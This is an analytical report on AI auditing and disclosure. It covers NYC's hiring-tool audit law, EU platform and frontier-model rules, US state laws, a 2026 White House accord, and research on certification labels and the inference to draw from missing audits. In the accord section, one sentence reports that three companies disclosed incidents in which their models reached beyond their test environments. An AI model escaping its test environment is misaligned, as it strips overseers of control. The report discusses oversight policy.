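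A good result can also draw attention to a danger that the whole industry would prefer not to discuss. Cigarette makers were reluctant to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if their own brand was less harmful than others. An AI developer might similarly hesitate to advertise that its model was less likely than its competitors' to help someone make a biological weapon.

*Competition and Disclosure* (Board, 2009) shows that competition can also keep companies from revealing their quality, even when doing so is free. Dranove and Jin explain that disclosure may intensify price competition, which can cost a company more than looking worse than it is. For example, if two sellers of hiring tools published similar audits, employers might choose the cheaper tool.

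Finally, a careful company may not want a certificate that careless ones can get. Dranove and Jin cite Edelman's study of TRUSTe, which certified websites as trustworthy. Edelman found that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones, and blamed TRUSTe's failure to check them properly.

### The industry's case for checks "where appropriate"

In its 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum supports outside assessments "where appropriate". It argues that a developer's own teams know its systems best, so outsiders should complement their work, not replace it. A model far from any dangerous level of ability may need only a few targeted checks, while one near or past that level might also need independent testing with new methods. The Forum presents this mainly as what its members do or are considering, since no agreed standard exists.

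Part of this case is convincing. If there are few qualified assessors, they should spend their time on the most dangerous models. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more auditing than the industry does, also accept that audits will always cost something and that companies and auditors should focus them where they are most useful.

The developer usually decides how much outside checking a model needs, based on its own tests of how close the model is to a dangerous level. If those tests underestimate the model, the developer will also order too little outside checking, even though an outsider could have caught the mistake. Soder and Oueslati's proposal avoids this by making an outside assessment the default, so that the developer has to justify leaving it out.

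### Which explanations fit the pattern

The evidence for these explanations varies considerably. Companies and their trade bodies give useful accounts of their reasons, but a company that feared a bad result would probably prefer to cite security.

| Explanation | What it mainly discourages | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The audit earns less than it costs | Commissioning | Theory; no direct measure of the reward for AI companies |
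| Readers can't tell whether an audit exists | Publishing | Direct evidence of hidden assessments in US health insurance; inference for AI |
| Trade secrets and security | Publishing | Direct for Anthropic, which redacted METR's assessment |
| Fear of lawsuits | Both | Inference, though companies often list legal risks |
| No agreed standard | Both | The industry's own account of frontier AI |
| Too few auditors | Commissioning | The industry's own account of frontier AI |
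| Weak demand | Both | Indirect, from other markets and from the questions suggested to investors |
| Doubt about passing | Commissioning | A consultancy's survey, which shows doubt but not its effect |

Comparing frontier developers with other companies is a rough way to test some of these explanations. Frontier developers have unusually valuable secrets, no agreed standards and very few qualified auditors, yet several have let outsiders examine their models or safety arguments and publish the results. Most of the 2,972 companies in the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO study face much smaller obstacles, especially for bias audits, but only about five of them cited one. If secrecy or a shortage of auditors were the main barrier everywhere, frontier developers should be the less open group.

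Governments, journalists and large customers press frontier developers for proof of safety much harder than anyone presses a typical retailer or bank about its AI. This suggests that most companies have no outside check to disclose mainly because demand for one is weak, although frontier developers also have more money and their products may be more dangerous. Secrecy and legal risk seem to better explain why developers that do allow a check publish only part of it.

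## What happens when outside audits are required or promised?

Requiring audits gets more of them published, but it does not make them thorough. New York City's law on hiring tools, the oldest AI audit mandate, has produced more than a hundred public audits. But employers can decide for themselves that the law does not cover them, and the city has caught few violations. The European Union has stronger rules for auditing large online platforms, and some published audits have reached unfavourable verdicts. The rules for frontier developers are newer, and the best-known US commitment, an accord that six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary.

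### New York City's hiring law

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) took effect in July 2023, after two delays. An employer that uses an automated tool to choose among candidates for jobs in the city must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

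The auditor calculates how often the tool advances people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The audit does not cover age or disability. A group's "impact ratio" is its rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. If a tool produces scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5, far below the four-fifths guideline, and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws would still apply, and anyone suing under them could use the published ratio as evidence. The fine for violating Local Law 144 itself is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

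### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to half an hour on each (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). They found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

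The students found no audit for about 95% of these employers, but nobody can tell from the outside how many of them were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a hiring tool, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the audit somewhere the students did not look, or decided that the law does not cover its tool. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

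The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could therefore use the same software, and only one of them would need an audit. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, writes that employers can properly say the law does not cover them as long as human managers play the predominant role in decisions. An applicant cannot check how much weight a manager gave to a score.

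Employers use this freedom. Consumer Reports emailed the employers in the study on the researchers' behalf, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

The study is a limited guide to the whole city. The researchers drew their sample mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, who tend to go into professional jobs, and they searched only a few months after the law took effect.

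### Audits that employers paid for and did not post

Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients with tools covered by the law had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took its audit down before their search began. An archived copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

Employers also have a financial incentive to withhold audits. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more, so an employer's lawyers might reasonably advise it to risk the fine. Nobody has shown that particular employers stayed silent for this reason, but the auditors' accounts are direct evidence that companies withhold finished audits even when the law requires them to publish.

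Withheld audits would also explain why the published ones looked so good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths guideline. Yet auditors in the companion study said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fail that guideline.

### What the published audits measured

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) had found 116 audits by November 2024, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. Some of these organisations were vendors, which the law does not require to post anything. Even so, one city's law led more organisations to publish audits than the number that cited an audit in the worldwide study by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO. The two counts cover different things, but it is hard to believe that so many employers would have published these figures without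 being required to.

Finding the audits took the researchers hundreds of hours, because the city keeps no public register. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, erasing the old one. An employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year, but the researchers found only 13 follow-up reports from 2024 for the 25 reports from 2023.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. In the earlier study, only nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8, but much of the difference could come from counting audits instead of ratios. The earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each. If low ratios were scattered at random, the chance that a report contained at least one would be 1 − 0.977³⁰, or about 50%. Low ratios probably cluster in a few bad tools, which would make the share of reports smaller, and Gerchick and colleagues had a larger and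 later sample. Even so, a low percentage in a summary is less reassuring if it counts ratios rather than audits.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several cases these applicants outnumbered those whose details were known. Suppose 1,000 men and 500 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 500 of the men and 225 of the women. The men's rate is 50% and the women's is 45%, which gives a comfortable impact ratio of 0.9. Now add 100 applicants who did not state their sex. If all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 225 out of 600, or 37.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75.

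Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that gave enough information. In the worst case, where all the missing applicants belonged to one group, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that this case is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure was 28%. The auditors had followed the rules, which require them only to state how many applicants they left out.

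The rules also let auditors omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids misleading results from tiny samples, but in the earlier study it removed a fifth of the ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups.

### Audits with none of the employer's own data

Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore post an audit that includes few of its own decisions, or none. The pooled results may not reflect its own, because employers choose their own cut-off scores. A tool might advance men and women at equal rates at a company where most applicants pass, but at very different rates at one that takes only the top 5%.

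JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools, and the audits seem to draw partly on the same underlying results. Gerchick and colleagues could not establish why, though the audits may innocently have pooled data from several companies. Even so, a reader of one company's audit would not have known that the numbers might describe applicants to other companies.

Where there are too few real applicants, the auditor can use test data, and about 16% of the reports did. In one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results don't show how the real tool scores anyone. In another, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

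These choices are possible because the city prescribed the statistic in detail but little else about the audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Access is especially difficult because the duty falls on the employer, while the vendor usually holds the model and its training data. The city can regulate employers within its borders, but vendors are often based elsewhere.

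Some companies then claimed far more than their audits could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

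### How the city enforced the law

Enforcement relies on complaints to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Applicants cannot sue under the law, and they would have to know that a covered tool was involved before they could suspect a violation.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. When they tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department.

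The failure was partly administrative. The department did not use its workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. The interviews and demonstrations would help because managers can explain how a score affects decisions, which reviewers cannot learn from a website.

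The law firm DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, which can keep the findings out of court. Stricter enforcement might therefore lead to both better public audits and more reviews that the public doesn't see.

Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether the law has made hiring fairer, because the published audits cover an unknown share of the tools in use. New York State lawmakers have proposed bills that would extend the rules to tools that merely assist a human and let applicants sue employers and vendors. Lawsuits could expose how employers use a tool, but they would also make employers more afraid to publish a bad result unless the law imposed heavier penalties for failing to publish.

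### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act removes much of this discretion. It applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission names the companies. Each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audits cover the risks from recommendation algorithms and advertising systems, which are among the most widely used AI products, although they are not AI audits as such.

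Article 37 of the Act gives the auditor a right of access to relevant data and the company's premises. The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audit's subject in the previous 12 months, may not charge a fee that depends on the result, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The audit must end in an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

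Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor also recommends changes. The platform then has a month to say what it will do and explain why it is rejecting any of the recommendations. Within three months of receiving the audit, it must publish both the audit and its response. It can remove confidential material from the public version, but regulators receive the full text. A platform that breaks the Act risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

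The platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024, and auditors had reached negative conclusions on some duties at several of them. Some auditors were therefore willing to report failures publicly even though the platforms had chosen and paid them. These findings are more informative than a series of passes, but they do not prove that the audits were strict enough, since a lenient auditor might report a few minor failures and miss a serious one.

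These audits are weakest where the criteria are vague. An auditor can test whether a company has a working public archive of its advertisements. It is much harder to decide whether a platform has taken "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to elections or children's health, as the Act also requires, and that leaves room for a platform to shop for a lenient auditor.

### The EU's code for frontier models

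The EU relies on outside evaluations instead of full audits for the most capable AI models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined that summer, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do.

A company that signs the code's chapter on safety and security agrees to have qualified, independent evaluators assess any model that could pose large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons. It may skip this if the model is at least as safe as another that has already gone through the full process, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when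 it judges the risk.

The second exception closely resembles the four-week search that Soder and Oueslati had proposed a few months earlier, and a developer that wants no evaluator could abuse it in the same ways. The first exception also depends largely on the developer's judgement, because the developer compares the two models. Many new releases are variations on an older model, so a generous reading could exempt much of what the public uses.

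The developer must send the evaluators' reports to the EU's AI Office or explain why there are none. The code asks for published summaries only if they are necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and these can leave out sensitive details. A developer could therefore satisfy the code while the public learns little about who tested a model or what they found.

Still, the code is backed by the AI Act, whose rules on general-purpose models the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials who doubt an evaluation can also demand more information, a power that rejected job applicants in New York don't have.

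### Illinois, California and Virginia

Three US states passed laws on frontier AI audits or auditors in 2026, each taking a different approach. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises them. The Coalition is a campaign group that commented on the Illinois bill and testified about the California ones, so its enthusiasm for the laws is to be expected.

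Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to undergo an independent third-party audit every year. It also sets requirements for accessing, keeping and publishing the results. Because the Act requires an audit, which the EU's code does not, a week of outside testing on one model should not be enough to comply.

The same Act requires each developer to publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, update it every year, and issue a transparency report before deploying a new or modified frontier model. These documents give an auditor something definite to check, but the developer writes its own framework and can make it easier to follow by promising less.

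California has worked on the supply of auditors. SB 813 asks the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to draw up standards and procedures for independent verification organisations (IVOs), the private bodies that would check AI developers. AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

Like other forms of accreditation, the registry could keep out unqualified auditors, but much depends on how broadly the state interprets "audit". The ProPublica journalists studied the Northpointe tool without a contract, licence or permission. A rule meant for paid auditors would do harm if it discouraged such work.

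Virginia's HB 797 directs the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how the state could license IVOs and to recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027 if the process goes to plan.

It is not clear whether states should start audits or set standards first. If audits begin before standards are agreed, as they may in Illinois, the first ones will vary widely, and New York's experience suggests that companies will choose the cheapest audit the rules allow. A state that waits for standards may wait for years, and those standards will be based on little auditing experience. The clear advantage of the Illinois approach is that regulators can learn from early audits, even poor ones, what they forgot to specify. But they have to read the audits to learn from them, and New York City's regulators did this badly.

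### Federal proposals

No US federal law requires frontier developers to undergo audits. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules, the same week that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the blueprint's first proposal as "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

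The effect of a federal law on audits would depend on its details. Congress could require a yearly audit nationwide, like the one in Illinois, which would spare developers a different audit for every state. It could also adopt the states' reporting requirements without the audits and bar states from requiring audits themselves.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

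1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are fixed.

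This design is familiar from banking and financial reporting, and on paper it is more complete than the EU's code because the outsider examines the company's controls as well as its models. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" could weaken it. A company might hire a firm to test one model for dangerous abilities and count that as the third layer, even though such a test shows little about whether the internal controls work.

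The accord had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" have its board committee meet to review whether it is complying.

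Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. Because of the order of the deadlines, an auditor could also start work a month before the company has settled the standards to audit against. A committee that meets in January will probably have management's account of the controls and, at best, an auditor's first impressions.

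A company that already works with an auditor should not find it difficult to hire one within four weeks. Anthropic, for example, could name METR or Accenture. Other companies may have to choose quickly from very few auditors, which favours whichever firm is available.

### What "independent" means in the accord

Desai, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, welcomes the accord but objects that it does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helped to design a company's safety controls and then assesses them. Nothing in the accord rules this out. A developer could keep its promise with either a thorough audit or a narrow test by a friendly consultancy.

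The objection is right, although Schellman sells AI assurance and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms like itself. Sarbanes-Oxley and the Digital Services Act both restrict the other services an auditor can sell to its client, and the accord's drafters could have done the same in one more sentence. Desai also asks for published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the assessors' work. The companies could adopt all of these without waiting for a law.

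### The case for a voluntary promise

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, and that the vice president praised this preference on the day of the signing. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), he appears to treat the accord as proof that an industry divided over safety can still govern itself. His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Anthropic's Amodei, who also signed, called the accord only "a start".

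The best argument for the accord is speed. If the companies keep to their dates, all six will have an external auditor three months after signing, while California is still organising its working groups and Virginia is still studying the question. A short agreement is also easier to revise than a statute when the technology changes this fast. The accord does not rule out legislation either. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

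The accord also avoids the worst problem in New York, because everyone knows which six companies made the promise and when it falls due. A company that has hired nobody by January cannot claim that the promise never applied to it. Journalists can ask the companies whether they have kept the promise. Because they are famous and have just signed a document beside the president, they have more to lose from an awkward answer than a little-known, mid-sized employer does.

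That pressure encourages companies to hire an auditor, which outsiders can easily see, but has much less effect on the audit itself. Under the accord, the auditor reports its findings to a committee of the company's own board. None of the deadlines requires a company to publish those findings or disclose how long the auditor spent or what it was allowed to examine. A company could meet every deadline, receive a damning report in the spring and keep it private without breaking its commitments. New York's employers withheld unfavourable audits even when the law required publication, so frontier developers probably won't publish theirs voluntarily.

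### An industry body to set the standards

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, which would in effect make them an industry standards body. They know more than anyone else about how frontier models fail, and Mascellino notes that three of the six had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments. If they shared what went wrong, an auditor examining any one of them would have a better idea of where to look.

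The risk is that companies will write standards they already meet. An industry body can be strict in the right conditions. US stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes rules, inspects its members and fines them. But brokers that deal with the public generally have to join it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. The six AI companies can leave their group at any time, and no agency has to approve their standards.

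As a middle option, the companies could draft technical standards while a public body decides whether they are strict enough, which is roughly how Brundage and colleagues imagine the oversight of auditors. California's working groups might also produce rival standards, written with people from outside the industry.

### The rules compared

All of these arrangements give the company a large part in finding its own reviewer, which creates a conflict of interest. They differ much more in whether the company can avoid review and whether the public sees a verdict. The platform audits suggest that these differences matter. Auditors chosen by the companies still published negative conclusions, under a law that specifies who must be audited, requires a verdict and requires the company to publish it.

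| Rule | Who must have an outside check | Who picks the reviewer | What is published | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers that rely heavily enough on a hiring tool, largely by their own judgement | Employer | Summary of the yearly bias audit | Fines of $500–$1,500 per violation per day, rarely enforced |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines that the Commission names | Platform, within rules on independence | Yearly audit and the platform's response, minus confidential material | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
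| EU code of practice | Developers that sign, with two exceptions | Developer | Summaries, only where necessary | AI Act fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Developer arranges the audit | Audit results, as the Act requires | State law |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Company | No duty to publish findings | A "morally binding" promise |

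## Does the absence of outside checks make a company's claims less believable?

The absence of outside checks makes a company's claims only slightly less believable, as long as such checks are rare. When hardly any company publishes an audit, nearly all careful companies don't publish one either, so a missing audit does little to tell them apart from careless ones. But the claims were weak evidence to begin with, because careless companies make them too. As for how people actually react, labels and certificates make them trust AI more in most experiments, but people are often too trusting when someone leaves information out.

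### What people say would help

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and asked whether each of eight safeguards would make them more willing to trust an AI system. Assurance by an independent third party came last, at 74%. The right to opt out of having one's data used came first, at 86%, and a human's power to correct or overrule the system received 84%.

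The order makes sense because a job applicant can use an opt-out or ask for a human review, while an audit gives them only an outsider's assurance that the tool is fair. Still, 74% is a large majority.

It is also easy to agree that an audit would help. People who agree may not trust a product less for lacking one, or even notice. In the same survey, 83% of people did not know of any law or policy on AI in their own country. Most of them probably don't know which companies have been audited either.

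KPMG helped to fund the survey and sells AI assurance, but the university researchers ran the study independently, and the low ranking of third-party assurance doesn't serve KPMG's commercial interest. The audit profession argues in the Center for Audit Quality's *Building Trust in AI* (2025) that auditors can help close a gap in public trust. Its evidence for the gap is a report by EY, another audit firm, in which people had little trust that companies would manage AI with the public's interests in mind. That is a reason to try audits, but it doesn't show that people would trust a company more after one.

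### Experiments with labels

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) tested how a certification label affects trust in AI. In their study, 302 people in Switzerland each chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. The participants then learned about an existing Swiss label for digital services, which involves an outside audit against 35 criteria, and rated the same systems again as if each had earned the label.

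| Use of AI | Trust without the label | Trust with the label |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Low-stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |

The label raised trust most where people were most wary, but they still trusted a labelled high-stakes system less than an unlabelled low-stakes one.

Everyone rated the systems twice, with the label explained in between, so some people may have guessed what the researchers were looking for and raised their scores to match. A second group that rated them twice without a label would have shown how large this effect was.

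The researchers also interviewed 12 people, who wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they certify. Some worried that the label could create "blind trust" because it does not report how accurate a system is. The criterion "fair user interaction" matched what only two of the 12 had expected it to mean, so a label can reassure people about something its auditors never examined.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the problem of repeated ratings by showing the label to some people and not to others. They ran three experiments with fictional AI systems, including one called MyJob that screened job applications. In the first, with 128 people, a simple label raised trust in the system's competence by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 232 people, it added 2.1 points, and a more detailed label that listed principles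 of trustworthy AI added 2.6.

The researchers recruited those two samples through social media and direct messages, and most participants were young and lived in Germany. For the third experiment, they recruited 846 people chosen to resemble the UK population, and the detailed label added only about 0.8 points. The label probably does increase trust, but the effect in the second experiment looks too large to expect from the general public.

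The third experiment also comes closest to testing what happens when a check is missing. Some participants saw one system with a label and one without, while others saw two without. Those who had seen a labelled system trusted the unlabelled one less. However, the researchers explicitly told everyone that the unlabelled system had not received a certification label. The result therefore shows how people react when someone tells them a label is missing, which companies rarely do.

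Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), however, found in *In seal we trust?* that seals on AI systems generally made no difference to trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. Participants most wanted verification, but they understood verification seals less well than the other kinds in the study. An unfamiliar auditor's name may therefore do little to increase trust in a company. De Almeida and colleagues may have made their label more persuasive by explaining that experts at a specialist foundation had checked the system.

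All of these experiments tested labels or seals, so they give no direct evidence on whether an external ethics board makes people trust a company more.

These studies also measured what people said rather than what they did. In the Swiss survey, 81% of respondents said they would rather use an AI system with a label, but the health plan ratings that Dranove and Jin describe led almost nobody to switch plans. Job applicants have even less chance to act on their preferences, because the employer chooses the software.

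### People are too trusting of silence

Disclosure theory predicts that buyers will assume the worst about anything a seller leaves out. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender decided whether to reveal private information to a receiver, who had to act without it if the sender stayed silent.

Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who stayed silent. Senders hid bad news because they expected it to work. They predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and they withheld more when they expected receivers to be more credulous.

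Receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback. Someone who keeps buying from the same shop may learn what its silence means, but a rejected job applicant never finds out whether a fairer tool would have accepted them.

This simple game involved no companies or AI, and a professional buyer might be more suspicious. But the result fits with the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, in which people did react once someone told them that a label was missing. A VoxEU column on this research concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". A regulator could, for example, require sellers of AI hiring tools to state whether or not an outsider has audited the product.

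### More trust in what?

Pfeuffer (2026) points out that people's trust in a system or company does not necessarily match its trustworthiness, meaning whether it deserves that trust. The label experiments could measure only trust, because the systems were hypothetical. MyJob, for example, did not exist, so there was no way to test whether it was fair and deserved people's trust.

To find out whether a certificate misleads people, researchers have to let them use a system that sometimes fails. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of research by others, describes an online experiment in which 644 people worked with an AI that identified bacterial infestations. Before using the AI, people given a certified system trusted it more (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87) than those given an uncertified one.

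After people had used the system, its reliability mattered most. An unreliable system disappointed them more if it was certified, and that disappointment reduced their trust. But people with an unreliable system were also more likely to follow its correct advice if it was certified, so certification didn't simply make them gullible.

Experience corrected the first impression because users could see how well the AI was doing. Many people affected by AI can't see this. An employer, for example, sees the applicants a hiring tool selects but seldom learns how good the rejected ones would have been. In cases like this, an undeserved certificate could mislead people for years. TRUSTe's seal for websites is a real example of such a certificate.

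### How much silence should count

Suppose 1,000 companies each claim that their controls against AI bias work, and a reader thinks 600 of the claims are true. The reader therefore starts with 60% confidence in any one company's claim.

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 companies are sound, and that 30% of the sound companies and 5% of the unsound ones publish an outside audit. Then 180 sound companies and 20 unsound ones publish, which leaves 420 sound and 380 unsound companies that don't. A reader's confidence that a silent company is sound should therefore fall from 60% to about 53%. Silence makes little difference here, even though sound companies are six times as likely to publish.

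The absence of a published audit should usually make even less difference, because audits are much rarer than this. If 1% of sound companies published an audit and no unsound company did, the lack of one would lower confidence that a company is sound only from 60% to 59.8%.

The lack of a published audit would be much stronger evidence against a company if audits were common. Suppose 600 of 1,000 companies were sound, and 90% of the sound companies and 20% of the unsound ones published audits. The companies that didn't publish would include 60 sound ones and 320 unsound ones, so confidence that such a company was sound should fall from 60% to about 16%. A reader should therefore compare a company with others in the same position. Almost no retailers have an AI audit, so the lack of one says little about any particular retailer. If five of the six companies that signed the White House accord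 have named an external auditor by January 2027, the sixth company's failure to do so will be much more worrying.

This also helps us judge the reaction that de Almeida and colleagues found. Seeing a certified product is a fair reason to think a little less of an uncertified one if it shows that sellers of such products can easily get certified. If the certificate is new or very expensive, a good seller may not have it, so the reader should hardly react.

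None of this makes an unaudited claim believable. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) notes that AI companies may be tempted to overstate how well their systems work or how committed they are to responsible AI, and that outsiders' limited access makes this easier. If 95% of sound companies and 90% of unsound ones say that their controls work, a reader who is 60% confident that a company is sound should be only 61% confident after hearing it say so. That confidence rests almost entirely on the reader's prior opinion of such companies, which silence about audits barely changes.

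### What a pass is worth

Suppose next that a law requires all 1,000 companies to have an audit and publish the result, so that none can hide a bad one. A strict auditor passes 95% of the 600 sound companies and 10% of the 400 unsound ones, which is 570 sound companies and 40 unsound ones. A reader can then be about 93% confident that a company that passes is sound.

A lenient auditor also passes 95% of the sound companies, but it passes 80% of the unsound ones too. That means 570 sound companies and 320 unsound ones pass, so a pass should raise the reader's confidence that a company is sound from 60% to only 64%. Both auditors pass the same share of sound companies and differ only in how often they fail unsound ones, which a reader cannot tell from a single favourable report.

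In every case, the calculation converts the starting confidence into odds, here 600 to 400, or 1.5, and multiplies them by how many times more likely a sound company is than an unsound one to produce the evidence. That ratio is 95/10, or 9.5, for the strict auditor's pass and 95/80, or about 1.2, for the lenient auditor's. The table shows the results for readers with different starting opinions.

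| What the reader learns | Starting at 20% | Starting at 60% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No published audit, where few companies have one | 16% | 53% | 87% |
| No published audit, where most sound companies have one | 3% | 16% | 53% |
| Pass from the lenient auditor | 23% | 64% | 91% |
| Pass from the strict auditor | 70% | 93% | 99% |
| Fail from the strict auditor | 1% | 8% | 33% |

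A strict audit is most useful to people who disagree, since a pass raises a sceptic's confidence in the company's claim from 20% to 70%. A pass from the lenient auditor changes almost nobody's mind. A fail is useful even from the lenient auditor, because it would reduce confidence from 60% to 27%.

Letting a company choose its auditor can weaken the evidence from a strict audit too. Without the law, an unsound company could hire one strict auditor after another and publish only a pass. If each auditor had an independent 10% chance of passing the company, it would have a 41% chance of getting at least one pass in five attempts. Nearly every sound company would also get one. A reader who saw only the published pass should then be about 79% confident that the company is sound, instead of 93%.

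These figures are invented, and hardly anyone has measured the real ones for AI audits. Someone would have to repeat an auditor's work to find out how often it passes bad companies, as Duflo and colleagues did with pollution readings in Gujarat. Until then, readers can at least check whether the auditor has ever published an unfavourable conclusion. An auditor that has dozens of clients and has never failed one is probably lenient rather than lucky in its clients.

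### Other grounds for belief

A reader can judge other evidence in the same way, by considering whether an unsound company would be less likely to produce it.

A company that makes a false claim may face a lawsuit or a fine, which should make it more careful. This helps most when the claim is specific. A vague claim like "We are committed to fairness" can hardly be false, but a company's lawyers would probably want to see the data before it published "No group's pass rate has fallen below 80% of the highest since January." However, legal liability deters only companies that expect someone to find out. When enforcing the city's hiring law, for example, New York City's regulator missed most of the potential problems that state auditors later found.

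The engineers who built the hiring tool know whether anyone tested it. If the company's claim were false, one of them might tell a journalist or regulator, so a long period without complaints is mildly reassuring. Silence is less reassuring if staff have signed strict confidentiality agreements or the company has punished people who spoke up. Members of an external ethics board can also warn the public if they are free to resign and explain why, as members of Axon's board did.

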